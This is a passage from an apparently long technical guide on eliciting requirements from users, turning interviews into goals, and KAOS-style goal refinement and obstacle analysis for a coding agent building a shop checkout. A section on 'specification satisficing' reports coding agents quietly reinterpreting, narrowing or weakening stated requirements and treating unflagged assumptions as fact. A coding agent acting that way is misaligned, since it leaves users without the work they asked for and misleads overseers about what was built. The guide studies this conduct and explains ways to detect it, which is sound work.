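With a limited number of questions, the agent has to choose between covering many topics and following up on a few. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, compared 21 interviewers who had AI support but no interview training with 22 who had training but no AI support. The AI-supported group covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5 on average) but asked about three times as many follow-up questions per topic and produced a slightly higher share of concrete, low-level requirements. Because the groups differed in both training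 and tools, the study doesn't show which caused these differences. For the shop, payments and fraud deserve follow-up questions, but page layout probably doesn't.

Human interviewers often ask leading questions, and an agent that has just read the code is likely to do the same because it already has a solution to propose. "Shall I get the response time under 300 milliseconds?" encourages the owner to say yes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests showing people a difficult case and getting their own judgement before revealing what the agent recommends. For example, the agent could ask the owner, "A payment times out and the customer presses Pay again. What should happen?" An owner who wouldn't have thought to list double charges can answer that immediately.

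Multiple-choice questions save the user typing but can lead them in the same way. In Yang and Wang's experiment, the program answering the questions could reply that none of the options matched and supply the right facts, but a hurried person may just pick the closest option.

### Recording the answers and stopping

The agent should record each question and the user's exact answer in a file outside the conversation, so that they survive when Codex compacts the thread. Reading the answers back to the user also helps, because people misspeak. Even the simulated client in *SWE-Clar*, which had the complete requirements, drafted about 300 wrong replies out of 4,418. A supervising model caught most of these before the coding agent saw them, but real users have no supervisor checking their answers.

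It's hard to know when to stop asking questions. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated user about 101 planned websites, and the effective questions often came late in the conversation. Li and colleagues found that when real clients revealed requirements missing from their first request, an average of 69% of these came out in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports interviewing early, but almost a third came out later.

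When Li and colleagues let two of the cheaper models they tested keep asking questions during the work, the share of tasks passing every test fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. They tentatively suggest that the models confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as new answers arrived. This is a reason to finish the interview before the work starts, even when the user is willing to stay. The agent can reasonably stop asking when no open question would change the result, provided it writes down any remaining guesses as guesses.

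### OSFoundry's loop of analysis and questioning

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worked design for this procedure. OSFoundry is a set of agents for building and modifying operating systems. Its specification agent interviews the developer before any code changes. The agent first reads the request alongside the relevant code, finds the components the change would affect, and identifies missing or conflicting information. It then "grills" the developer with focused questions. After each answer it analyses the code again, which may raise new questions. The loop ends when the developer and the agent agree on the intended behaviour, the limits of the task and the constraints of the system.

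The agent then writes a technical specification and a Plan. The Plan lists goals, non-goals, the parts of the system that may change, and observable success criteria. In one example, the task is to stop one group of unprivileged programs from using up a pool of network labels that all programs share. The non-goals rule out changes to the existing interfaces and to routing, and the Plan lists two source files as the parts that may change.

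Non-goals include work outside the task and existing properties that must not change. The shop's goal text had no non-goals heading. Such a heading would have given the fraud rule an obvious place and, if left empty, might have prompted the owner to ask what belonged there.

The design has two weaknesses. The stopping rule depends on agreement, but a developer and an agent can believe they agree while meaning different things. The specification agent also checks its own Plan and specification for omissions and contradictions, and it may well miss a rule it left out of both. On 11 Linux bug-fixing tasks, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex running GPT-5.5. That result covers the whole system, including separate review and a store of expert knowledge, so it doesn't show how much the questioning contributed.

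### How much agents learn by asking

*SWE-Clar* comes closest to an interview followed by an unattended run. Li and colleagues built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and some project files, and could question a simulated client without limit. The client then became unavailable. Li and colleagues started two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent built the software, which had to pass acceptance tests. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted.

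They also ran two models without an interview and with the complete requirements supplied at the start. The table gives the share of tasks that passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No questions | After an interview | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Interviewing the user helps a lot, but it closes only 50–60% of the gap. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored highest after an interview, at 67%.

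The agents never asked for most of the missing information. By the end of the interview, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

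Knowing a requirement doesn't guarantee acting on it either. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly and then wrote code that failed the corresponding test. *PersonaCUABench* found a bigger gap on tasks that involved finding information. When agents asked about an omitted requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were absent from the task.

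The agents in *SWE-Clar* could still see the whole interview while they built the software. Writing a goal text adds another step where requirements can be lost, and *SWE-Clar* doesn't measure that step.

### From the transcript to a list of goals

*Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) measured how well a language model turns an interview into goals. The study used 34 transcripts of graduate students interviewing other students about web applications they knew well. Afterwards, each interviewer listed the goals that the interviewee had described.

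Sharfuddin and Breaux used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to list the goals in each transcript, giving it four speaker turns at a time and advancing two turns each time. They then prompted it to identify the phrases each goal was based on. Because the results varied from run to run, they repeated the extraction ten times, grouped similar goals with a clustering algorithm, and kept one goal at random from each group. For 15 of the transcripts, they then used GPT-4o to link broader goals to the narrower ones that refine them.

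GPT-4o's goals matched 173 of the 249 goals that the interviewers had listed (69%) and included 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. Sharfuddin and Breaux report a match rate of 62.0% because they divide by all 279 distinct goals. They judged 98.7% of GPT-4o's traces to the source text correct. In a sample of 550 pairs of goals, GPT-4o was right 72.2% of the time about whether one goal refined the other. This is a looser test than whether a set of subgoals guarantees its parent.

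The 98.7% figure doesn't account for the 76 missed goals, because tracing starts from each goal on the list and looks for the user's words that support it. If GPT-4o had extracted only one goal from each interview and quoted its source correctly, its tracing accuracy would have been 100%. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the user's words and check that each goal they express is on the list.

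The study also shows two ways goals get lost. When GPT-4o read a whole transcript at once, it extracted the most goals from the first three tenths and the fewest from the last tenth, so a requirement the user remembers at the end is especially likely to be missed. The four-turn window largely fixed this. The clustering also lost goals, because one group contained both "Push code to version control" and "Edit text-based files", and keeping one meant discarding the other. An agent condensing the shop's interview could similarly merge the rule on double charges into "all existing tests must pass".

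A newer model missed fewer requirements but added more that had no match in the reference set. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on twelve roughly hour-long interviews at a security company. At its best setting, the model found every explicit requirement, but 27% of its list had no match. At the other settings, it found 94% to 100% of the explicit requirements, and up to 59% of its list had no match. Judging by the percentages, the reference set had only about 16 requirements, so one more miss would have changed the result noticeably.

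*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included GPT-5.5, found that performance depended strongly on the task, which is a reason not to apply either extraction result directly to coding agents. In both extraction studies, the models read interviews between people and could write lists of any length, whereas a coding agent summarizes its own interview in at most 4,000 characters.

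### Labelling items as stated, inferred or assumed

A user can check a draft more easily if every item in it has one of three labels:

- **Stated:** the user said it, and the record quotes the words.
- **Inferred:** it follows from something the user said or from a project file, and the record gives the source and the reasoning.
- **Assumed:** nothing settled the matter, so the agent chose.

*TRACER* (2026) applies similar labels to the answers of agents that use tools. It requires every quote to match its source character for character, which a program can verify. The same rule would stop an agent from labelling its own paraphrase as "stated". If the user only said "yes" to a suggestion, the record should include the suggestion, because the wording was the agent's.

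Labels work only if the agent applies them honestly, because an unflagged assumption looks just like a fact. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, has separate categories for agents that flag their assumptions and agents that treat unsupported information as established.

Yang and Wang tested a version of this idea by having Codex record the source of each value in its specifications. The "assumed" label appeared in all eight wrong specifications but also in most of the right ones, so it shows the user where to look but doesn't identify the error. The label was more useful for choosing questions. When Codex could ask only about items it had labelled as assumed, it asked six questions instead of 59, none of them about complete briefs, and got 47 specifications right instead of 50. That seems a good trade for most jobs, though perhaps not for code that charges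 people's cards.

Here are the labels for the checkout example, with one inference and two assumptions added:

| Item | Label | In the goal text? |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment falls from 12% to 8% | Stated | No |
| 95th-percentile response time falls from 900 ms to under 300 ms | Stated | Yes |
| The payment provider stays | Stated | Yes |
| The existing tests pass | Stated | Yes |
| The shop charges nobody twice | Stated | No |
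| The shop confirms no order before its fraud check clears | Stated | No |
| Small orders wait for the fraud check too | Inferred | No |
| Faster responses will reduce abandonment | Assumed | No |
| Response times on a test server match those that customers get | Assumed | No |

The goal text would score 100% for tracing, although half of the stated items are missing from it. More questions wouldn't have prevented these three omissions, because the owner had already given the answers. The agent should go through the table and put every stated item into the goal text or a file it refers to, unless the user agrees to drop it. Whoever audits the goal before the run can use the same table.

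Requirements can be lost in the interview and again when the agent writes the goal. If the owner has ten requirements but mentions only six, and the agent includes three of those six in the goal, the goal covers 30% of what the owner wanted.

### Needs nobody voiced and people nobody asked

People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and some preferences are hard to put into words. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes such preferences as tacit knowledge that takes significant effort to extract. The best model that Jin and colleagues tested uncovered only 32% of the unstated requirements overall, and the models found almost none about visual style.

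Asking users to describe what they do instead of what they want can help. In Sharfuddin and Breaux's interviews, the students answering questions had the application open and narrated each step. The shop's owner could go through one purchase and one refund in the same way, and might then mention that customers need a receipt, which the owner would probably not think to list as a requirement for a faster checkout.

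An agent can also propose requirements that the user hasn't stated. The system built by Sivakumar and colleagues does this in a separate step, using the interview and a description of the company's tools, and gives a rationale for each suggestion. On average, the company's experts rated 75% of the suggestions as useful. That rate is good for suggestions but too low to treat them as instructions, so an agent should ask the user about each one before adding it to a goal.

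The user may also be the wrong person to ask. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give the example of an order system that uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that close because payment took too long. If someone asks for a separate "expired" status, the code change may look like one new value and a few extra conditions, but a payment may arrive after its order has expired, older client software may not recognize the new status, and the analysts have to decide when to start counting it. Wang and Liu ask who has the authority to accept the remaining risk. In some organizations one person can accept it for everyone, while in others a safety or compliance office has to agree separately. Their framework is a theory that still needs testing, but it suggests asking in any interview who else depends on the change and who has to approve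 it.

The shop's owner can speak for the business, but perhaps not for the staff who investigate fraud, and certainly not for the 1,200 customers who abandon a checkout each day. If the owner says that customers leave because the pages are slow, the label "stated" means only that the owner said so. The agent can't interview those customers, but if the shop's logs record the step at which each one left, it can read the logs before writing the goal.

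## Goal refinement: checking that the written goal serves the user's purpose

An agent could include everything the owner said in the goal and still not know whether doing all of it would reduce abandonment to 8%. Goal refinement is the KAOS method for checking this. The engineer writes the purpose at the top, lists below it what the software and everyone else will do, and checks whether those actions would be enough to achieve the purpose.

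### Asking "why" and "how"

In a goal model, asking why a goal matters identifies its parent, the goal it serves, and asking how to achieve it identifies its subgoals. In one of van Lamsweerde's railway examples, train doors must stay closed while the train is moving. Asking why leads to the parent goal of safe transportation, and asking how the railway achieves safe transportation leads to another subgoal, avoiding collisions.

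Closed doors and no collisions form an AND-refinement, because safe transportation needs both. Avoiding collisions has an OR-refinement, because either of two different railway designs is enough. The railway can keep two trains from ever occupying the same block of track, or it can keep every train far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time.

The shop's goal text starts with a response time, requiring the checkout to respond in under 300 milliseconds. Asking why gives the parent goal, which is that fewer customers abandon the checkout. Asking why again gives the reason for that goal, which is that the shop completes 400 more orders a day.

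Asking "why?" again is useful at this point because the abandonment rate can fall without the shop getting more orders. Suppose the shop starts showing its delivery charge on the product pages, and 500 of the customers who used to abandon a checkout each day no longer start one. Customers now abandon 700 of 9,500 checkouts a day, or 7.4%, which beats the target, but the shop still completes 8,800 orders a day.

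Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, suggest a format that makes this kind of mistake easier to see. Each goal gets a measure with a precise definition, the cases it covers, its current value and its target. For London's ambulance service, one measure is the share of reported incidents that an ambulance reaches within 14 minutes, which is currently 80% with a target of 95%. For the shop, the measure could be completed orders per day, currently 8,800 with a target of 9,200.

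The questions need a stopping point. A KAOS model stops at the highest goals still within the system's scope. For a checkout, "the shop makes a profit" is too broad a goal to guide the work.

Asking how to reduce abandonment brings up alternatives to speed, such as a lower delivery charge or a shorter form. An agent that goes straight to improving response time chooses one option without showing the owner the others. People who commission software seem to care about this choice. In his 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, van Lamsweerde reported that decision makers studied goal models carefully and paid special attention to the alternatives.

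### Completeness, consistency and minimality

In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde requires a correct AND-refinement to meet three conditions. Let G be the parent goal, G₁ to Gₙ its subgoals, and D the domain assumptions.

```text
Completeness:   {G₁, …, Gₙ, D} ⊨ G
Consistency:    {G₁, …, Gₙ, D} ⊭ false
Minimality:     {every subgoal except Gᵢ, D} ⊭ G,   for each i from 1 to n
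```

**Completeness** means that the subgoals and domain assumptions together guarantee the parent goal. This is the satisfaction argument applied to one step of the model at a time.

The easiest way to test completeness is to look for a counterexample. Van Lamsweerde describes a tool that gives a logic solver the subgoals, the assumptions and the negation of the parent goal to check whether they can all be true together. If they can, the solver prints an example sequence of events, which often points to the missing subgoal. A person can do the same with a goal written in English by trying to describe a situation where the goal is met but the purpose fails. In the shop's case, customers could still leave because of the delivery charge, however fast the checkout is.

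**Consistency** means that the subgoals and the assumptions can all be true at once. It's a separate condition because contradictory statements entail everything, so a goal that contradicted itself would pass the completeness test automatically. (Goals that clash only in particular circumstances need the methods of conflict detection.)

**Minimality** means that the argument fails if any subgoal is missing. The clause about keeping the payment provider fails this test as a subgoal of reducing abandonment, since the argument for 8% doesn't depend on it. But the owner asked for it, so it presumably serves another goal, such as honouring a contract, and asking why would reveal which one. If nobody can name a goal that a clause serves, the agent probably added it, and the owner can strike it out.

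The domain assumptions need as much attention as the subgoals. Van Lamsweerde separates domain invariants, which are known to hold in every state, from domain hypotheses, which the engineer only assumes. For example, "Train doors are either open or closed" is an invariant, while "The tracks are in good condition" is a hypothesis that someone should check.

### Refinement patterns and the missing percentage point

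Proving from scratch that every refinement is complete is slow. KAOS therefore has a catalogue of refinement patterns, which are common ways of splitting a goal. Researchers have already proved these patterns correct, so an engineer can pick one and fill in the details of the goal.

Using the patterns doesn't require formal logic. By 2004, a university spin-off had applied KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, and van Lamsweerde reported in the keynote that most of them involved no formal analysis. Informal use of the patterns still exposed missing goals and overlooked alternatives. This account comes from the method's own developer and describes projects whose customers were pleased, with no comparison group, so it is better evidence that the patterns are usable than of how much they help. The projects were also far bigger than a typical goal text, with medium-sized ones taking three to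 eight person-months.

The **milestone pattern** splits a goal into stages. "If C, then eventually T" becomes "if C, then eventually M" and "if M, then eventually T", where M is an intermediate state. For an ambulance to reach an incident in time, the service must allocate one, the crew must set off, and the ambulance must arrive. In van Lamsweerde's worked example, each stage succeeds more than 95% of the time, but the failures accumulate and the whole job succeeds only 92.8% of the time, below the required 95%. A written goal can fall short in the same way even when each of its clauses looks good enough.

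The **case pattern** splits a goal according to the situations that can arise. The cases must cover every possibility without overlapping. This pattern is easy to confuse with an OR-refinement, which offers a choice of designs, but here the same design must handle every case.

The shop needs the case pattern. A customer who abandons a checkout leaves either while waiting for a page or at some other time, and this split is a domain invariant, meaning it always holds. The agent's goal text depends on a much less certain hypothesis, that slow responses cause at least 400 of the 1,200 abandoned checkouts each day.

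Suppose the owner now reads the logs, which record the step at which each customer left. Of the 12 percentage points of abandonment, 3 are people who left while waiting. The other 9 are people who left at some other time, many of them on the page that shows the delivery charge. In daily numbers:

- 300 customers leave while waiting.
- 900 customers leave at other times.
- The owner wants the total to fall from 1,200 to 800.

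Even if the checkout responded instantly and nobody left while waiting, 900 customers would still leave for other reasons. That is 9% of customers, which is above the owner's 8% target. Because a domain assumption was false, the agent can meet every clause of its written goal and truthfully report success, yet still fall short of the owner's purpose by at least 100 orders a day.

The 9% figure assumes that all 300 customers who no longer had to wait would buy, but some would leave when they saw the delivery charge. If they left at the same rate as everyone else who got that far (900 out of 9,700), abandonment would be about 9.3%. On the other hand, the logs record where people left but not why, so some of the 900 may have left because earlier pages had made them impatient. An owner who suspected this could first speed up the checkout for a small share of customers and measure the result.

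A complete refinement has to deal with both cases. Here is one possibility, with further invented numbers:

```text
Abandoned checkouts fall from 1,200 to 800 a day
├── Departures while waiting fall from 300 to 50
│   ├── The 95th-percentile response time is under 300 ms  [checkout software]
│   └── At that speed, at most 50 customers a day
│       leave while waiting                                [domain assumption]
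└── Departures at all other times fall from 900 to 750
    ├── The delivery charge falls from $6 to $4            [owner]
    └── At $4, at most 750 customers a day
        leave at other times                               [domain assumption]
```

The arithmetic now works, since 50 plus 750 is 800, and the argument fails without any one of the lines. Both domain assumptions could still be wrong, but they are written down and the owner can test them. The original goal text contains only one of the four lines at the bottom.

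### Giving each leaf goal to an agent that can achieve it

Refinement stops when a single agent can be responsible for each leaf goal, meaning each goal at the bottom. Van Lamsweerde uses "agent" broadly, for any active part of the system. In the refinement above, the checkout software is responsible for response time and the owner for the delivery charge. The coding agent can't lower the charge, so it can't reach 8% by itself, and the owner would want to know that before the run.

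An agent can only be responsible for a goal it can achieve. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde describe each agent by the quantities it can monitor and control. They prove that an agent cannot realize a goal if and only if at least one of five problems is present. The shop examples are not from the paper.

| Problem | What it means | Example from the shop |
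|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The goal depends on something the agent can't observe | A coding agent on a test server can't see customers leave |
| Lack of controllability | The goal requires a change the agent can't make | The checkout software can't make a customer pay |
| Reference to the future | The right action now depends on what happens later | Reserve stock only for customers who will go on to pay |
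| External unachievability | Outside events can make the goal impossible | The payment provider takes 400 ms to reply and the limit is 300 ms |
| Unbounded achievement | The goal has no deadline, so the agent can postpone it forever | "Abandonment will eventually reach 8%" |

Letier and van Lamsweerde wrote about the parts of a running system, whereas a coding agent builds the system but isn't part of it when it runs. The test therefore applies to both the system and the agent. The finished checkout must be able to do what each clause of the goal text requires, and the coding agent must be able to observe whether it does.

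Their definition also rules out achieving a goal by doing more than it requires. In one of their examples, a mine pump must be on when the water is high. A controller that can't read the water level could satisfy the goal as written by leaving the pump on permanently, but they don't accept this as a way of realizing the goal. Similarly, a checkout that refused every order would satisfy the goal of never confirming an order before its fraud check clears.

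Each problem has its own remedies. For example, an engineer can add a deadline to an unbounded goal. When what matters can't be monitored, the usual remedy is to find something observable that correlates with it.

In their aircraft example, the autopilot must enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, but it can't observe that movement directly. The engineer replaces "the plane is moving on the runway" with "the wheels are turning", and then replaces that with "the wheel sensor is sending pulses", which the autopilot can observe. Each replacement produces a goal about the observable quantity and a claim that this quantity matches the real one. The claim that a plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning is a domain assumption, and it is false when the plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

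The shop's agent did half of this when it replaced abandonment with response time. This kind of substitution is normal and often necessary, but the agent never wrote down the claim that faster responses would reduce abandonment, so the owner could not correct it.

### How agents talk themselves into less

The shop's false assumption could have been an oversight. But coding agents also add premises deliberately, in the sense that they consider doing what the user asked and then reason their way to doing something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good-enough option.

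Their definition builds on the satisfaction argument. Let r be a requirement, T the task description, and B the agent's own premises at the moment it commits to a choice. B includes what the agent took from the description and whatever it has concluded since. The agent satisfices on r if it considers a choice a⁺ but commits to another choice a°, where:

```text
T, a⁺ ⊨ r      the rejected choice meets the requirement as the task states it
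T, a° ⊭ r      the accepted choice does not
B, a° ⊨ r      the accepted choice does meet it, given the agent's own premises
```

Something in B must therefore be doing work that the task description doesn't support. Wang and Zhang call these extra premises the reason.

One of their examples comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to let a conversion succeed partly, keeping the fields that worked and recording the ones that failed. A method called `refine` then had to repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields". An agent running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is what the task required. But if the new data didn't cover one of those fields, its original error would disappear. Nobody had asked for the error to be kept, but to keep it, the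 agent chose to merge all the old and new input, which allowed new data to overwrite fields that were already correct. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed 2 of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

When Wang and Zhang made the agent reconsider, it found a version that both kept the error and left the good fields alone, and that version passed all 69 tests.

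They sort the reasons into four types. Each type amounts to a premise the user never gave, as the shop examples (also added here) show.

| Reason | Premise the agent adds | A version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement has another reading, and this choice satisfies it | "Reduce abandonment" means "remove the delays that cause it" |
| Narrowed scope | Some situations the requirement covers won't arise | No customer will press Pay twice |
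| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | The owner will be content with 9% |
| Perceived conflict | The requirement clashes with another one, which should win | The owner cares more about speed than about fraud clearance |

The argument is valid only with the added premise. If no customer ever presses Pay twice, and nothing else causes a repeat charge, a checkout with no protection against double charges never charges anyone twice. Some of these premises may be true, but the owner is the person to confirm them.

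### Getting the agent to report its added premises

Asking an agent to look for its mistakes doesn't work well here, because the agent has already accepted its choice and doesn't see it as a mistake. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, instead sends the agent a message just before it writes code. The message appears to come from the people who wrote the task and may revise it. It asks where the agent concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from the way the task states it. For each case, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason. This puts the agent in the role of an adviser on the task's wording, which gives it a reason to mention such choices.

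The sender of the next message admits that the earlier message didn't come from the task's writers, apologizes, and confirms that the task hasn't changed. Before deciding anything, the agent lists the alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check them against the task description. It then decides and finishes the job.

Wang and Zhang tested the method on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the average share of tasks solved over four runs rose from 44.25% to 50.22%, and the cost rose from $0.64 to $0.90 per task. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own output, reached 46.24% at $2.02 per task. DeCRIM, which splits the task into a list of requirements and has the model check its work against each one, scored 44.25%, the same as the model without any of these methods.

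The DeCRIM result matters for goal refinement because most people would start by asking an agent to check a draft goal's requirements one by one. But an agent that has interpreted "preserving" to allow overwriting will mark that requirement as met.

Wang and Zhang also removed parts of SATISFIX to see which ones mattered. They compared single runs with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
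| Full method | 49.6% |
| Without the adviser role | 43.4% |
| Without the reconsideration step | 47.8% |
| Ordinary self-correction instead of both | 44.2% |
| No intervention | 43.4% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the adviser role. But the gap between 49.6% and 43.4% is only seven tasks out of 113, and the unmodified agent's score had a standard deviation of about three percentage points between runs, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain. A comparison across tasks also suggests that the adviser role helps. In the 61 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reported and reconsidered at least one such choice, SATISFIX solved 55.7%, against 47.1% for the unmodified agent. In the other 52 tasks, the figures were 42.3% and 40.9%.

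Satisficing also appears to be common. GPT-5.6-Luna's reports contained 90 instances, most often a reinterpretation, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained 227 across 105 of the 113 tasks, most often a narrowed scope. These counts are rough because two AI agents labelled the reports, a researcher checked only the labels they disagreed on, and some reports describe a choice the agent hadn't yet made.

These findings all concern agents that received a task description from someone else, so applying them to self-written goals is an inference. It seems reasonable, since an agent that reinterprets a requirement while planning code could do the same while condensing an interview. The consequences could also be worse. In the study, the task description stayed the same, and the agent could return to it. When an agent satisfices while drafting a goal, the weakened version becomes the goal text, so a later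 check against that text won't reveal the problem.

The owner should therefore ask after the agent has drafted the goal but before it sets it, and the draft should be checked against the interview record. The owner could send a message that, unlike Wang and Zhang's, would be true: "I may revise what I asked for. Where does your draft differ from what I said? Give my words, your version and your reason."

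The question can reveal choices that the agent considered, but probably not a requirement that it forgot. A long list of answers may also be a bad sign. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more such choices, it solved 44.4%, compared with 54.2% without the intervention. An owner who gets a list like that should probably make those choices personally.

### Whether the method fits unpredictable agents

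Some researchers doubt that GORE suits language models. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, argue that its methods assume agents that behave consistently, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic. They add that GORE treats obstacles as exceptions, while these agents need "must not do" rules as primary constraints, and that it produces specifications for code when these agents need prompts. They conclude that designers should adapt GORE rather than adopt it unchanged. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) criticizes KAOS and a related method, Tropos, on similar grounds. Both methods assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand, while a generative agent is built around a language model with random outputs.

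Yu and Zhao address a different task, specifying what a language-model agent should know and do when it advises bank managers. Their product is the agent, whereas the shop's product is a checkout, which is ordinary software. Completeness is a relation between statements about the checkout and its customers, so it doesn't depend on who or what writes the code. With an instant checkout, abandonment is at least 9% whether a person, a predictable program or a language model built it.

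KAOS also allows for unpredictable agents. Its agents have always included people, and van Lamsweerde defines agents as components that have a choice of behaviour. The ambulance model allows for crews who press the wrong button or take the wrong vehicle. The formal version of KAOS treats agents as non-deterministic, and an extension gives each goal a required and an estimated probability of success. The 92.8% for ambulances is one of those estimates. The extension weakens completeness a good deal, requiring only that the parent goal have some chance of success when the subgoals hold. For an uncertain goal, it is therefore useful to ask how likely success is and whether that is enough. Van Lamsweerde listed goals that a system can only partly satisfy as a significant problem in several of the industrial projects.

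The complaint about "must not do" rules is weaker still, because avoid goals are a basic type in KAOS. The complaint about prompts is stronger, because a theorem prover can't check an English goal text until it has been translated. A person or a model therefore has to judge whether the subgoals are enough. Most of the industrial KAOS projects did not use formal proofs, but they had trained analysts.

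Other researchers already use these methods for systems built from language models. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies AND/OR refinement to agents, splitting "execute tool" into parsing the call, validating its parameters, carrying out the action and returning the result. *ArgRE* (2026) bases a system in which several agents negotiate requirements on KAOS, partly because KAOS has explicit refinement links. These projects show that the notation can be applied to such systems, but not that it prevents failures.

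The objection is right on one point, responsibility. In KAOS, an agent is responsible for a goal only if every possible run of that agent satisfies the goal. Nobody can promise that about a language model or a person, and KAOS treats a goal assigned to a person as an assumption. A goal assigned to a coding agent should be treated the same way. "The agent won't edit the existing tests" is an assumption if it appears only in the goal text. If the owner makes the test files read-only and gives the agent no way to change that, the owner can rely on the operating system to enforce the rule instead of relying on the agent.

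## Obstacle analysis: finding how the goal can be met and the user still harmed

Goal refinement checks whether the subgoals would achieve the purpose if everyone did their part, while obstacle analysis looks for ways a goal could still fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier explain in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a journal might set the goal "Reviewers return their reports within four weeks," but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind or may never have received the request.

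### A retry that charges customers twice

Suppose the shop's agent has sped up most of the checkout and turns to the payment step. The payment provider usually replies quickly but sometimes takes several seconds. The agent adds a time limit with an automatic retry, so if no reply arrives within 300 milliseconds, the checkout stops waiting and sends another request. This makes the longest waits much shorter.

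In 1% of checkouts, however, the provider has already charged the card but its reply is late. The checkout treats the charge as failed and sends a second request, so the customer pays twice. At 10,000 checkouts a day, that is 100 double charges.

The tests don't reveal this. The agent's benchmark uses a mock payment service, a small program that imitates the provider, and the mock always answers in 50 milliseconds. The time limit never expires, the retry code never runs, and every test passes. The live shop can meet its speed target too, because the target doesn't cover the slowest 500 checkouts a day. (A checkout that hits the time limit has already taken 300 milliseconds, so the retry doesn't even help with the target. It only shortens the slowest waits.)

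The owner ruled out double charges in the interview, but the agent omitted that requirement from the goal text. Anyone who looks only for obstacles to the goal text will think about what could keep the checkout slow and will see the retry as part of the fix. The analysis therefore has to start from everything the user stated, including what the draft omits.

### What counts as an obstacle

Let G be a goal and Dom what the engineer knows about the domain. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's definition, a condition O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

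```text
Obstruction:          {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
Domain consistency:   {O, Dom} ⊭ false
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The first line requires that O, together with the domain knowledge, guarantees that the goal fails. The second requires that O can happen. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate the second test with a device whose alarm must sound whenever it is running at low pressure. An alarm that stays silent during startup is not an obstacle to this goal, because the device is never starting up and running at the same time.

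A set of obstacles is complete if avoiding all of them guarantees the goal:

```text
{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G
```

Whether a list of obstacles is complete depends on what the engineer knows. In the aircraft example, the autopilot relies on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn when it moves on the runway. Three obstacles to that assumption are wheels that aren't out, blocked wheels, and aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the engineer also knows that the wheels of a moving plane always turn when none of the three is present. Otherwise, there may be a fourth obstacle. Nobody is likely to know a live online shop that thoroughly, so even a long list of obstacles doesn't prove that a goal text is safe.

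### From the negated goal to an obstacle tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a goal at the bottom of the refinement, because specific goals are easier to break than broad ones.
2. Negate it.
3. Work backwards through the domain knowledge to find conditions that would make the negation true. Repeat this for each condition until it is concrete enough to imagine happening.
4. Estimate how likely each obstacle is and how severe its consequences would be.
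5. Resolve the obstacles that matter, then check any new goals for obstacles of their own.

For an achieve goal, the engineer can shorten step 3 by listing the conditions the goal needs and negating each one. For example, an invited person attends a meeting only if it takes place, the date still suits them, and they have the right date in mind. The obstacles are a meeting that someone keeps postponing, a last-minute problem, and a wrong date in someone's calendar. For an avoid goal, such as the rule against double charges, the engineer looks for conditions that would cause the forbidden event.

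Here is the derivation for the shop:

```text
Goal:       The shop charges each order at most once.
Negation:   The shop charges some order twice.
Domain:     The provider charges twice if it receives two valid requests
            for an order and treats the second as a new charge.
Domain:     The provider can charge a card and reply after 300 ms.
Design:     The checkout sends a second request if it has no reply
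            within 300 ms.
Obstacle:   The provider charges the card, replies after 300 ms, and
            treats the valid retry as a new charge.
```

The obstacle passes both of van Lamsweerde and Letier's tests. Given the domain knowledge and the design, it guarantees a double charge, and it occurs in 1% of checkouts.

Before the run there is no retry, so the "Design" line doesn't exist yet. But the owner doesn't have to predict what the agent will write. Asking what could produce a second charge is enough to bring up retries along with other causes:

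```text
The shop charges a customer twice for one order
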